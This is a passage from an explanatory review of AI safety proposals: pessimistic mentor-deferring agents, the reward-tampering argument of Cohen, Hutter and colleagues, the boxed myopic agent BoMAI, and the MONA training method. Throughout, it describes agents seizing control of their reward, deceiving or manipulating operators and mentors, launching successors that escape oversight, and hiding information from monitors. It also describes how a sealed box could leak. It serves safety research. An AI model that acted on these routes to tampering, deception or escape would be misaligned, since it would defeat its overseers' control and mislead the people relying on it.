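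Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust, because its trigger is internal. If something unexpected goes wrong, a mentor can take over and redirect the agent or shut it down.

That seems right about the button, but the agent may still be able to see handovers. Suppose a lamp visible to the agent comes on whenever the engineer takes over. The agent has never seen anyone but the engineer choose settings while the lamp is on. Acting differently from the engineer at those times would be unprecedented, so the agent plans to copy the engineer. If copying earns 0.6 instead of 0.8, the agent would prefer the lamp to stay off, and might try to influence whatever it thinks turns the lamp on. Hiding the lamp would help, although the agent might notice the engineer's arrival just as easily.

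### What reward the operator enters

The rewards in the agent's formula are the scores the manager types in. Higher scores raise V whether the plant is running better, the manager has been misled, or someone else has taken over the keyboard.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) uses Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, as its example. In one of AIXI's world-models, reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. This is true, so the model will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If AIXI could then take over the world and give itself maximal reward, it would. Cohen and colleagues describe this as the correct way for a reward maximiser to behave. They argue that no designer can close every loophole against an agent that might gain arbitrary power, although many known cases of programs exploiting their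 objectives look like careless design.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne developed the argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Applied to the plant, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will think of at least two explanations for its rewards. Either they depend on how well the plant runs, or they depend on the numbers that somebody types.
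2. Both explanations fit the data, because the manager has always typed numbers that reflect how well the plant runs. The agent has no strong initial bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
3. The agent understands the value of experiments, and it can test the two explanations cheaply by entering a number itself.
4. If it has enough ways of affecting the world, it can probably find one that gives it lasting control of the keyboard.
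5. People would try to take the keyboard back, and a sufficiently advanced agent would defeat them.
6. **Thus:** the agent will probably take control of its reward, with catastrophic results.

The catastrophe comes from the agent's efforts to protect its control. Even after it receives the maximum reward, it can improve its prospects by making interference less likely, and more energy and equipment always help a little. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that, under two assumptions, such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. The Decoder's article about the work concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

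The third premise depends heavily on what happens after a failed experiment. Suppose the agent normally earns 0.8 and the discount factor is 0.99. If its reward depends on the manager's opinion of the plant, the agent loses a single minute's reward, or 0.008 of value, by trying to use the keyboard once. If its reward depends on the keys, it gains 0.2. The experiment is worthwhile if the probability that the keys determine the reward is at least 4 per cent. But if the manager would permanently shut the agent down after a failed attempt, the agent risks 0.8 to gain 0.2, and that probability must be at least 80 per cent. Close monitoring could therefore deter the agent, as long as it can't find an experiment that nobody would notice.

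Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses another reply, that these systems may not optimise reward. Reinforcement learning changes a neural network so that it repeats behaviour that earned reward. The resulting network might care about the plant, or about something else, and never think about the keyboard. This is a serious objection to arguments about trained networks, but it doesn't apply to the Bayesian agents here, which maximise reward by definition.

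Designers can also make tampering less attractive. If L is 99 and the Golden Handcuffs agent normally earns 0.8, a 0.2 per cent chance of permanent disaster is enough to deter it from seizing the keyboard. If the manager usually enters a reward of 0.99, a 0.01 per cent chance is enough. A short planning horizon could also remove the incentive by making later gains worthless to the agent.

### Why an unprecedented takeover is useless

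Cohen and Hutter prove a more general result about incentives, which they call "Change is useless". They define an event E as possibly instrumentally useful from the current history if, at some later history, some policy's next action would make E happen and the policy would still have positive value at that point, meaning that the agent could expect some reward from then on.

The corollary is that if E hasn't happened yet, it isn't possibly instrumentally useful to the pessimistic agent. This holds for the same events as the precedent theorem, with at least the same probability, because both results rely on the top set containing μ_E, the world-model in which E ends all reward. Cohen and Hutter call the result "fairly trivial" but relevant to people who worry about agents' incentives.

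Let E be the event that the agent enters its own score for the first time. If the result covers E, the agent also has no reason to prepare for E, for example by copying the manager's password or befriending the security guard. A rule against touching the keyboard wouldn't have this effect, because the agent would still want the higher score and could look for ways around the rule. But each way around the rule is a separate event with its own constant c_E, and β must be high enough for all of them.

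The result also removes a possible incentive to manipulate the mentor. The pessimistic agent may repeat what the mentor has done safely, but it has no reason to trick the mentor into causing E first. In μ_E, rewards end when E happens, whoever causes it, so until the mentor has set the precedent, the agent expects no reward after E.

### Persuasion has precedents

People often argue for better scores. An engineer may write a shift report that describes a good batch at length and mentions a leak only at the end. If engineers have done this while acting as mentors, and rewards have continued, then trying to persuade the manager has a precedent, so neither the precedent theorem nor the corollary rules out the agent doing the same.

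One precedent may be enough for the pessimistic agent. Golden Handcuffs can require more, but ordinary persuasion would soon produce them. When L is 1,000 times the threshold, for example, 36 precedents are needed. If one report per eight-hour shift persuaded a mentor to set a precedent, mentors would set all 36 in 12 days.

Pessimism about the source of reward doesn't close the gap either. In Cohen and Hutter's informal keyboard example, the agent holds back because seizing the keyboard might leave the operator dissatisfied. Successful persuasion leaves the operator satisfied, as these illustrative values show:

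| Plan | Value if reward follows the keys | Value if reward follows the manager's satisfaction | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the plant and report honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Seize the keyboard | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Convince the manager that the plant is running better than it is | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the top set contains only these two models, the agent deceives the manager. It wouldn't if the set also included a third model, in which reward depends on how well the plant is really running. But managers make mistakes, and each time the manager gives a high score to a shift that went badly, the third model predicts the wrong reward and loses weight, while a model based on the manager's beliefs doesn't.

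The precedent theorems still limit how far persuasion can go, because persuasion may have unprecedented effects. If nobody has ever switched off a certain alarm, a short program can detect the first time someone does, so the agent has a reason not to talk the manager into switching it off. Short programs can also detect the first run of ten top scores, or the first month with an average above 0.85. An agent that persuaded the manager too successfully would soon cause an unprecedented event of this kind.

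That leaves a range in which the agent can freely persuade the manager. If the manager has given 0.9 to good shifts, the agent can argue for 0.9 after some bad ones, as long as the pattern of scores isn't new in any simple way. A program that recognised undeserved scores would have to work out how well the plant was running from the same readings that misled the manager. Such a program would probably be very long, and it can't exist if the readings don't contain the answer.

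Designers could try to prevent precedents by forbidding mentors to argue about scores. This might work for direct requests, but it would be much harder to stop mentors from ever presenting information in a favourable light, since every report has to leave something out.

### What people come to treat as normal

A change in people's standards can affect both the mentor and the operator. It may change what an engineer does when the agent defers and what scores the manager gives. Of these two, only the scores enter the agent's calculation.

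Suppose the manager, who is the agent's operator, takes 0.1 off its score whenever a minor alarm sounds. The agent can gain up to 0.1 by convincing the manager that these alarms are harmless. The engineers who mentor the agent read the same explanations and start to ignore the alarms too. The agent gains nothing from this, but the next time it defers, it will hand over to an engineer who ignores these alarms. So even an agent that is indifferent to its mentor may corrupt the mentor's judgement while trying to please its operator.

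This is a good reason to keep the two roles apart, as Cohen and colleagues do in their 2021 design. But if the two people work at the same plant, they will probably still influence each other.

The agent is unlikely to plan a month-long effort to influence its mentor. At a discount factor of 0.99 and one action a minute, a reward 30 days away has a weight of about 10^(−189). The mentor's standards could still drift over a month, without the agent planning it, if each small act of influence brought the agent a reward within an hour or two.

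Kosoy avoids this problem by assumption. In the 2019 model, the mentor's policy is a fixed function of the state, so the agent can change what the mentor does only by changing the state. The engineer's belief that the alarms are harmless would have to be part of the state. If the agent had misled the engineer into taking harmful actions in that state, the engineer would violate the condition that the mentor never lowers long-run value, and the theorem would no longer apply.

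Kosoy's broader assumption, that the mentor also stays out of corrupt states, covers persuasion. If the mentor would never take an action that makes the rewards or advice unreliable, the agent won't either, whether or not persuasion has precedents.

But the assumption is hard for people to satisfy. An engineer who never says anything seriously misleading may still exaggerate occasionally. The agent can then exaggerate too, even every day if it gains from it. After a thousand exaggerations, one more might be enough to make the manager's scores unreliable. To satisfy the assumption, an engineer in the same position must have no chance at all of making that last remark. People seem unlikely to know when they have reached such a point, especially if the earlier remarks have influenced them.

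One possible improvement is to treat corruption as a matter of degree, which would cover gradual changes in values. Designers could then limit how much more often the agent exaggerates than the engineer does, instead of asking only whether the engineer might ever exaggerate.

### Successors that don't defer

Ebtekar and Cohen warn that an agent could also escape its mentor's control by creating a successor without the same restrictions. They list mechanisms for preventing this among the important directions for future work.

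A second agent could be useful to the original as a tool. For example, it might control the pumps every second while the original controls the reactor every minute. The original can't be building it to escape the mentor, since by definition its plans contain no mentor. It would want the successor to earn high rewards and avoid unfamiliar risks, as those affect V. But it would see no purpose in programming the successor to hand over control, because handovers never happen in its plans, so it could leave the safety trigger out.

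The precedent theorems may help, because the first launch of an independent program is probably a fairly simple event. But engineers often write control scripts and leave them running. After they have done this several times, launching a program isn't new, and it may take a very long program to distinguish a routine script from a capable agent. A successor could also act in the world without its actions appearing as actions in the original agent's history, so a later handover of the original's controls wouldn't affect the successor.

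Designers could remove some of the precedents by forbidding mentors to launch programs that keep running. They could also require every control program to stop when the engineer takes over. Either measure would be easier in a closed plant than for an agent with internet access.

### Evidence from language models

Experiments on language models provide evidence that training on approval can reward misleading behaviour. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training models to earn human approval made people more likely to accept the models' wrong answers, but didn't make the models better at the tasks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) found that some models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate users who were vulnerable to it and behave normally with the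 rest, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

More recent experiments support the same conclusion. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to convince its judge of wrong answers. The silent teacher in the experiment by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues earned its reward by keeping the student quiet.

These results support the concern about rewards, because in each case the system learned to influence whoever or whatever determined its reward. They provide little evidence about the other targets, since none of the systems had a mentor who could take over. The systems also lacked the pessimism that might restrain the Bayesian agents, and a language model's training only roughly approximates the reward maximisation that defines those agents. The results therefore show that the incentive can affect real systems, but not how strongly it would affect the idealised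 ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, on how well people resist AI systems that do try to persuade them. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

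The researchers had told the AI systems to persuade the participants, so the study shows that the systems can manipulate people, but not that they tend to. The participants also weren't engineers judging the safety of a plant. Specialist knowledge might make an engineer harder to persuade about a reactor, though perhaps not about a part of it that only the agent understands.

The researchers also found evidence that the AI systems' advantage came from presenting more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system that was limited to human writing speed and message length. Designers could impose similar limits on the agent's messages to its operator and mentors. That might make it no more persuasive than a well-coached expert, but such an expert could still mislead a tired manager. Designers could further restrict the agent to sending only instrument readings,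 but it could still choose settings that made those readings look good.

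## Whether boxed and myopic designs answer the objections

An agent with a long planning horizon can gain by influencing anyone whose later decisions affect its reward. Designers could shorten the horizon, so that later decisions don't count, and seal the agent off from the world until its reward is settled. Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), does both and still learns from a mentor. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the horizon to a single action and relies on an overseer to judge the later consequences.

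### A conversation in a sealed room

BoMAI can't run a plant directly. It works on a computer in a sealed room, and its only actions are short texts on a screen. But the plant's manager could consult it, for example about next month's production schedule:

1. The manager, acting as the operator, enters the room and starts an episode. The door locks.
2. BoMAI prints a text, and the manager types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
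3. If the manager presses the button to leave early, the computer records a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door opens.
4. The manager leaves and may act on the advice. The next episode starts when an operator returns.

BoMAI maximises only its total reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, and by then that episode's rewards are fixed. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it has no incentive to seek power outside the room.

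They also state that having a human in the loop "is not a safety measure", so safety has to come from the room and the short horizon. The operator is there to score work that no program can score, such as a research proposal. For simpler tasks, a program could give the rewards.

### How BoMAI uses its mentor

BoMAI defers to the mentor for whole episodes and, like Mentee, is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Before each episode, it multiplies the expected information gain by a constant, η, and defers with that probability, or with certainty if the product is above 1. When it does not defer, it picks its single most probable world-model and follows the policy that earns the most reward in the episode under that model.

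The limited-exploration theorem puts a finite bound, B, on the expected sum, over all episodes, of the squared probability that the agent defers to the mentor. The mentor therefore controls, on average, at most √(nB) of the first n episodes. If B were 100, the limit would be 1,000 of the first 10,000 episodes and 10,000 of the first million.

B is probably far larger. It equals η times the entropy of the prior (a measure of the agent's initial uncertainty), divided by the product of the prior weights of the true environment and the mentor's true policy. If both weights are 2^(−100) and the numerator is 1, B is about 10^60, and the bound is not useful until BoMAI has completed more than 10^60 episodes.

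According to the human-level theorem, BoMAI's expected reward in an episode will, with probability 1, eventually stay at least as high as the mentor's, to within any fixed margin. Like the theorems for Mentee, it assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to earn far more than any human would, but they don't prove it. Once the operator is satisfied with BoMAI's work, the designers could dismiss the mentor, although they would lose the guarantee of further improvement.

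### Why the prior penalises memory

The room removes the incentive to seek outside power only if BoMAI's world-model represents the room correctly. In one possible world-model, A, the reward is the score the manager types. In another, B, it is the number the computer's memory ends up holding, even if somebody changes that number later. Both models predict every reward correctly as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so the evidence can't show which is right. But under model B, BoMAI could gain by tricking the manager into starting a process outside the room that eventually alters the memory.

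Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior. Each world-model is a program with two phases. During an episode, it predicts observations and rewards using ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory and can compute what has changed outside, but it can't output predictions. Each model's prior weight includes a factor b^ℓ, where b is between 0 and 1, so models that need more memory during an episode start with less weight.

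Model A can treat the outside world as unchanging until the episode ends. Model B has to output rewards during the episode that depend on what people do afterwards, so it must simulate those people within its limited memory. With b at one half, each extra cell halves a model's weight. If model B would otherwise have 1,000 times the weight of model A, needing ten extra cells would bring its weight below model A's.

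The safety theorem calls a world-model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode have caused. The proof has three parts:

1. BoMAI's most probable world-model eventually predicts the results of BoMAI's own policy almost perfectly.
2. If b is small enough, this model also eventually uses no more memory than the true environment requires, with high probability.
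3. By assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true environment. The most probable model must therefore eventually be benign.

As b approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI's model becomes benign and stays benign approaches 1.

The third part relies on Cohen and colleagues' Space Requirements Assumption, which is roughly that modelling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. This seems reasonable, but the two tasks may overlap. In 2019 Cohen opened a forum thread, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and awarded prizes for objections to an earlier version of the design, which penalised computing time instead of memory. David Krueger won a prize for pointing out that a world-model could reuse its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. For example, to predict the manager's replies, it may have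 to simulate the manager's expectations about the plant, which would already do some of the work of simulating the plant. Cohen replied that the argument only needs some of the outside simulation to be no help in predicting the room. That may be enough for a perfect model, but the smaller the unhelpful part is, the more extreme the penalty has to be.

### A small test of the assumption

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. They used the width of a neural network's widest layer as a rough measure of its memory. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest such width among the networks that scored above the median and compared it with how many numbers describe the task's state.

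Larger tasks tended to need wider networks. Balancing a pole on a cart, a task with four numbers, needed a width of 24, while a two-legged walking task with 24 numbers needed 400. Difficulty also matters, since a harder version of the walking task with the same 24 numbers needed 1,600. A pendulum task with three numbers needed a width of 8, less than the 20 needed for a car task with two.

The comparison is only loosely related to the assumption. The networks had learned to act in these environments, not necessarily to model them accurately, and nobody had tried to make the networks as small as possible. Cohen and colleagues present the data mainly to show that researchers can test the assumption. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would be much closer to the case of a room inside a world.

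### Building the room

The operator would sit in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete boxes. An outer Faraday cage would block electromagnetic signals. The computer would be in the inner concrete wall, where the operator could see the screen but not touch the machine. The operator would type by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rose in either vacuum, the system would erase the computer's memory and blow up the installation. Cohen and colleagues think the operator's job would still be much safer than a coal miner's, and that a nation or large company could afford the room.

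The hardest leak to stop is vibration through the solid support under the glass box. The proposed solution is to cancel most of the vibration and mask the rest with random noise. The proposal also covers the possibility that an operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

Cohen described the room in the thread and said he wasn't worried about unknown ways of sending information, because nobody outside would know how to detect the signals. One commenter still wouldn't trust such a room with a superintelligent AI, since an unknown effect might move matter outside even if nobody was listening for a signal. Cohen conceded the point, but he thought it unlikely that such effects exist and quite unlikely that an isolated person or computer could produce them.

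The same commenter suggested that an AI with no wish to leave doesn't need a perfect box. But Cohen pointed out that BoMAI's lack of interest in the outside world depends on the box being secure. If BoMAI could get a message out during an episode, someone outside might change its reward before the episode ended, so it would have a reason to recruit that person. The box therefore can't be an independent backup if the incentives turn out to be wrong.

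### Persuasion inside the room

BoMAI has a strong incentive to persuade its operator, because the operator's scores are its reward. Wei Dai argued that it would manipulate the operator into giving maximum reward if it could. He gave a probability above 0.9 that hypnosis or something similar would be its best strategy if the conversations were long enough. Cohen expected manipulating operators to be fairly hard compared with other tasks.

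Even a single question can give BoMAI a reason to lie. In Wei Dai's example, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If BoMAI says "yes", the operator will leave and BoMAI will get no reward for the rest of the episode. If the episode has 60 steps and the operator asks at the start, BoMAI can earn at most 1 by truthfully answering "yes", but up to 60 by convincingly answering "no". A manager who asked whether the reactor was about to fail would have the same problem. Wei Dai suggested replacing the 60 rewards with one for the whole episode, which would remove the incentive to keep the operator in the room but not the incentive to please them.

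Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may deceive its operator, but they don't consider this failure dangerous, so designers can keep adjusting the system until it works. For example, a second operator could watch the first for signs of hypnosis and end the episode if any appeared. The designers could also ask BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. Wei Dai objected that BoMAI would choose that argument for its persuasiveness too, so the designers would need a counterargument to it, and so on through a rapidly growing tree of arguments.

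Another commenter thought that manipulation kept the design safe, since BoMAI would never try anything harder than manipulating its operator. On this view, making operators harder to manipulate would make other routes to reward, such as tampering with the electronics, more attractive. Cohen disagreed, saying that the safety comes from the secure box. If he is right, designers can safely choose operators who are hard to manipulate, as long as the box is secure.

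### Effects carried out by the operator

Wei Dai worried that BoMAI might earn high scores by teaching the operator a world view in which generosity to BoMAI makes sense. The operator might still believe these ideas after leaving the room and spread them, which could do lasting damage even though BoMAI would gain nothing from it.

Cohen thought such an outcome unlikely because nothing in BoMAI's objective selects for it. Most people with an unusual motive can't take over the world, and BoMAI has no incentive to teach them how. He compared the risk to that of the first nuclear reaction, when people were right to ask whether the unprecedented heat would ignite the atmosphere.

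Wei Dai replied that repeated adjustments make an accident more likely, because each new version might find a different form of manipulation. If each version had a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic manipulation, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 versions would be about 39 per cent. This weakens the claim that designers can safely learn by trial and error, although nobody knows whether 1 per cent is close to the true figure.

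BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high scores. Cohen and colleagues don't find this very worrying, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

A more ordinary danger is that the manager follows bad advice. BoMAI gains nothing by hiding the twelve-step valve sequence in a production schedule, and the sequence is unlikely to appear there by chance. But BoMAI also has no reason to leave out a danger that the manager won't notice. If schedules that overwork the pumps have higher projected yields, and those projections impress the manager, BoMAI will tend to recommend such schedules. The safety theorem doesn't cover this, because BoMAI isn't trying to affect the plant. No adviser design could rule out all such effects, because, as Cohen acknowledged, BoMAI is useful only through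 its effects outside the room.

### Danger before the limit

The safety theorem guarantees that BoMAI's world-model eventually becomes benign, but it does not limit how long this takes. The most probable model could be like model B for any finite number of episodes before then. One commenter noted that the argument works only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. Avoiding such traps is the same problem that mentors are supposed to solve.

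Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would be safe much earlier. The mentor can repeatedly show it that opening the door ends the rewards, and it should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible, although they call it hand-waving.

Letting the mentor control many episodes at the start helps only partly. By the end of those episodes, BoMAI might have rejected the models that need too much memory, but it would have had little practice at predicting the effects of its own policy. Cohen conceded that a risky period could follow, but argued that BoMAI would have to be confused to be dangerous during it. Designers also couldn't easily tell when this period was over. In the 2021 version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues treat the world-model as a black box, since it may contain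 nothing people would recognise as a description of the world.

Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for suggesting that a short program could simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might predict BoMAI's observations accurately for a long time so that it comes to rely on their predictions, then make a false one that leads it to do what they want. Each false prediction would reduce the weight BoMAI gives their world-model, so they could do this only a limited number of times, but once might be enough. Cohen argued that the penalty on computing time would count against such a slow simulation. The published prior instead penalises memory use during episodes, and the simulated beings could do much of their planning between episodes, when memory use isn't penalised, so it is unclear whether this newer prior works any better against them.

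A smaller b makes the theorem's guarantee stronger but delays learning. At b = 1/2, a world-model that uses a million more cells than a cruder one starts a million bits behind and overtakes it only once its better predictions have made up the difference. At b = 1/1,000, it starts about 10 million bits behind. Cohen and colleagues don't calculate how small b needs to be.

### Whether the advice would be useful

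Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, objected that BoMAI gives answers that look good to a human rather than answers that are actually good. For example, the manager has to score a 30-day schedule before leaving the room, when no one has tried it yet. Christiano expected people who relied on BoMAI to fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers.

Cohen suggested that operators could improve with practice. A cancer researcher could ask for a proposal, test it outside the box, and return better able to judge the next one. Some tasks also need no human judgement. An automatic system could make a protein that BoMAI designed, measure how it behaves and set the reward based on the result, though the equipment would have to be inside the box.

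Cohen also described a version that would reward BoMAI for making its operator better at prediction. After reading BoMAI's answer, the operator would make a prediction about a randomly chosen question, and people would later check it against outside events. BoMAI's world-models would treat those events as independent of its answer, so it would have no incentive to change them. He wasn't confident that this would work. With a poor scoring rule, BoMAI might just tell the operator to predict that every new drug will fail, because most do.

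### Approval in place of foresight

Unlike BoMAI, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) is a practical training method whose agent can act in the world. It has no mentor, because the agent chooses every action and an overseer only scores it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

reward(s, a) + expected future rewards

MONA replaces the second term, so that the agent maximises

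reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the plant's agent could recalibrate a pressure gauge to read low, then run the reactor harder without setting off an alarm. Recalibrating earns 0 now and 0.9 at the next step, while leaving the gauge alone earns 0.1 now and 0.6 at the next step. Ordinary training favours recalibrating, by 0.9 to 0.7. Under MONA, the later rewards don't count. If the overseer sees no particular benefit in recalibrating and gives both actions the same approval, leaving the gauge alone scores 0.1 higher, even if the overseer doesn't realise that recalibrating is part of a trick.

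Farquhar and colleagues call such a trick multi-step reward hacking, which means getting a high reward for an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. MONA doesn't stop single-step reward hacking. If the agent could convince the overseer that recalibrating was useful maintenance, it would earn approval immediately.

### Three experiments

In two of the experiments, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on tasks with two steps. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary training let the reward for the second step influence training on the first step.

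In the first task, a model wrote ten tests for a program, and a second model scored whether the tests were valid and correct. The first model then wrote the program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. Over ten runs with each method, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Ordinary training produced higher measured reward than MONA, but the resulting programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. Models trained with MONA also wrote such easy tests during training but didn't learn to rely on them.

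In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Over five runs, the ordinarily trained models learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. For example, one described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than an English applicant's identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality, these models did much worse, which showed that their decisions depended on it. MONA's models scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing it did not affect their scores.

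The monitor had little to do with this result. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third task was a grid game in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Each box is worth 1 and each step costs 0.01, so an intended solution that took 10 steps would earn 0.9, while a trick that took 20 would earn 1.8. An agent trained with MONA didn't learn the trick, but agents with a long enough horizon did. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to play well, but at some horizons it still played well without using the trick.

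These results show that MONA works against multi-step reward hacking. They are weaker evidence about agents that understand more than their overseers. The language tasks had only two steps, and in the grid game the researchers calculated the approval scores from a policy that already behaved as they wanted. An overseer of a superhuman agent wouldn't have such a policy.

### What the overseer can't foresee

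Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback of MONA with move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. At the plant, the agent could learn a surprising production method only if an engineer could see in advance why each step might help.

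The overseer could get help with predictions, but some kinds of help make the tricks possible again. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward, and so raise the approval for the summary that contained it.

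Designers also have to define a step small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. Farquhar and colleagues admit that this could be a severe restriction for a strongly superhuman agent, and nobody knows how small the step would have to be. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

MONA also removes only the incentive that training gives a model to pursue multi-step tricks. The model may still have longer-term goals from another source, such as a stable character its developers gave it, and these could lead it to pursue such tricks anyway.

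### Whether they are held to a human level

BoMAI's theorem sets a minimum for the agent's reward at the mentor's level, but no maximum. When BoMAI acts alone, it can print a text that no mentor would ever write, because the design relies on the room for safety rather than on avoiding novel actions. Its reward can therefore be far above human level, but the quality of its advice may not be, because the operator has to recognise a good answer within one episode.

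MONA has no mentor to set a baseline, so it guarantees no minimum performance. It can still produce an agent that outperforms its overseer, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. An engineer who could never have found a way to raise the yield above 95 per cent might see at once why each step of the agent's method would help. The Golden Handcuffs agent would avoid a yield that high simply because it was new, whereas MONA lets the overseer distinguish good novelty from bad. The MONA agent loses only the improvements that nobody can foresee, but those may be most of the improvements a strongly superhuman agent could make.

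### Whether people can cope with what only the agent understands

BoMAI's mentor takes over only between episodes, so they never have to finish a procedure that BoMAI started inside the room. A confused mentor also does little harm there, since the worst they can do is print a poor text for the operator to read. This answers most of the objection as it applies to the mentor. But the engineers who follow BoMAI's schedule may find themselves halfway through a plan they don't understand, and they would have to start a new episode to ask BoMAI about it.

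MONA gives its overseer part of a mentor's advantage. A mentor is unlikely to perform the twelve-step valve sequence because nothing steers them towards it. Under MONA, nothing in training steers the agent towards the whole sequence either, since it earns no reward for how the steps combine. It would complete the sequence only if each movement happened to look useful by itself. But training still favours whatever the overseer overrates within a single step, so the agent can learn to exploit the overseer's blind spots at that level. The overseer may have many more blind spots if the agent has already taken the plant into unfamiliar conditions.

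### Whether the agent gains by influencing people

BoMAI gains nothing by influencing its mentor, because the mentor acts only in other episodes and BoMAI ignores the rewards in those. But it does have an incentive to influence its operator, because it maximises only the operator's scores. It can plan its persuasion over a whole episode, for example by spending the first 20 steps winning the operator's trust and the next 40 exploiting it.

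An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it can gain by influencing its current reward and approval, but not later reward or approval. If its overseer takes 0.1 off the score whenever a minor alarm sounds, the agent gains nothing today by making the overseer more relaxed about tomorrow's alarms. It can still gain by telling the overseer what they want to hear, and if it does this every day, the overseer's standards may drift anyway.

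Designers could bring BoMAI closer to MONA by ending each episode after a single exchange. BoMAI would then have no time to build trust, but it would still choose the message most likely to earn a high score.
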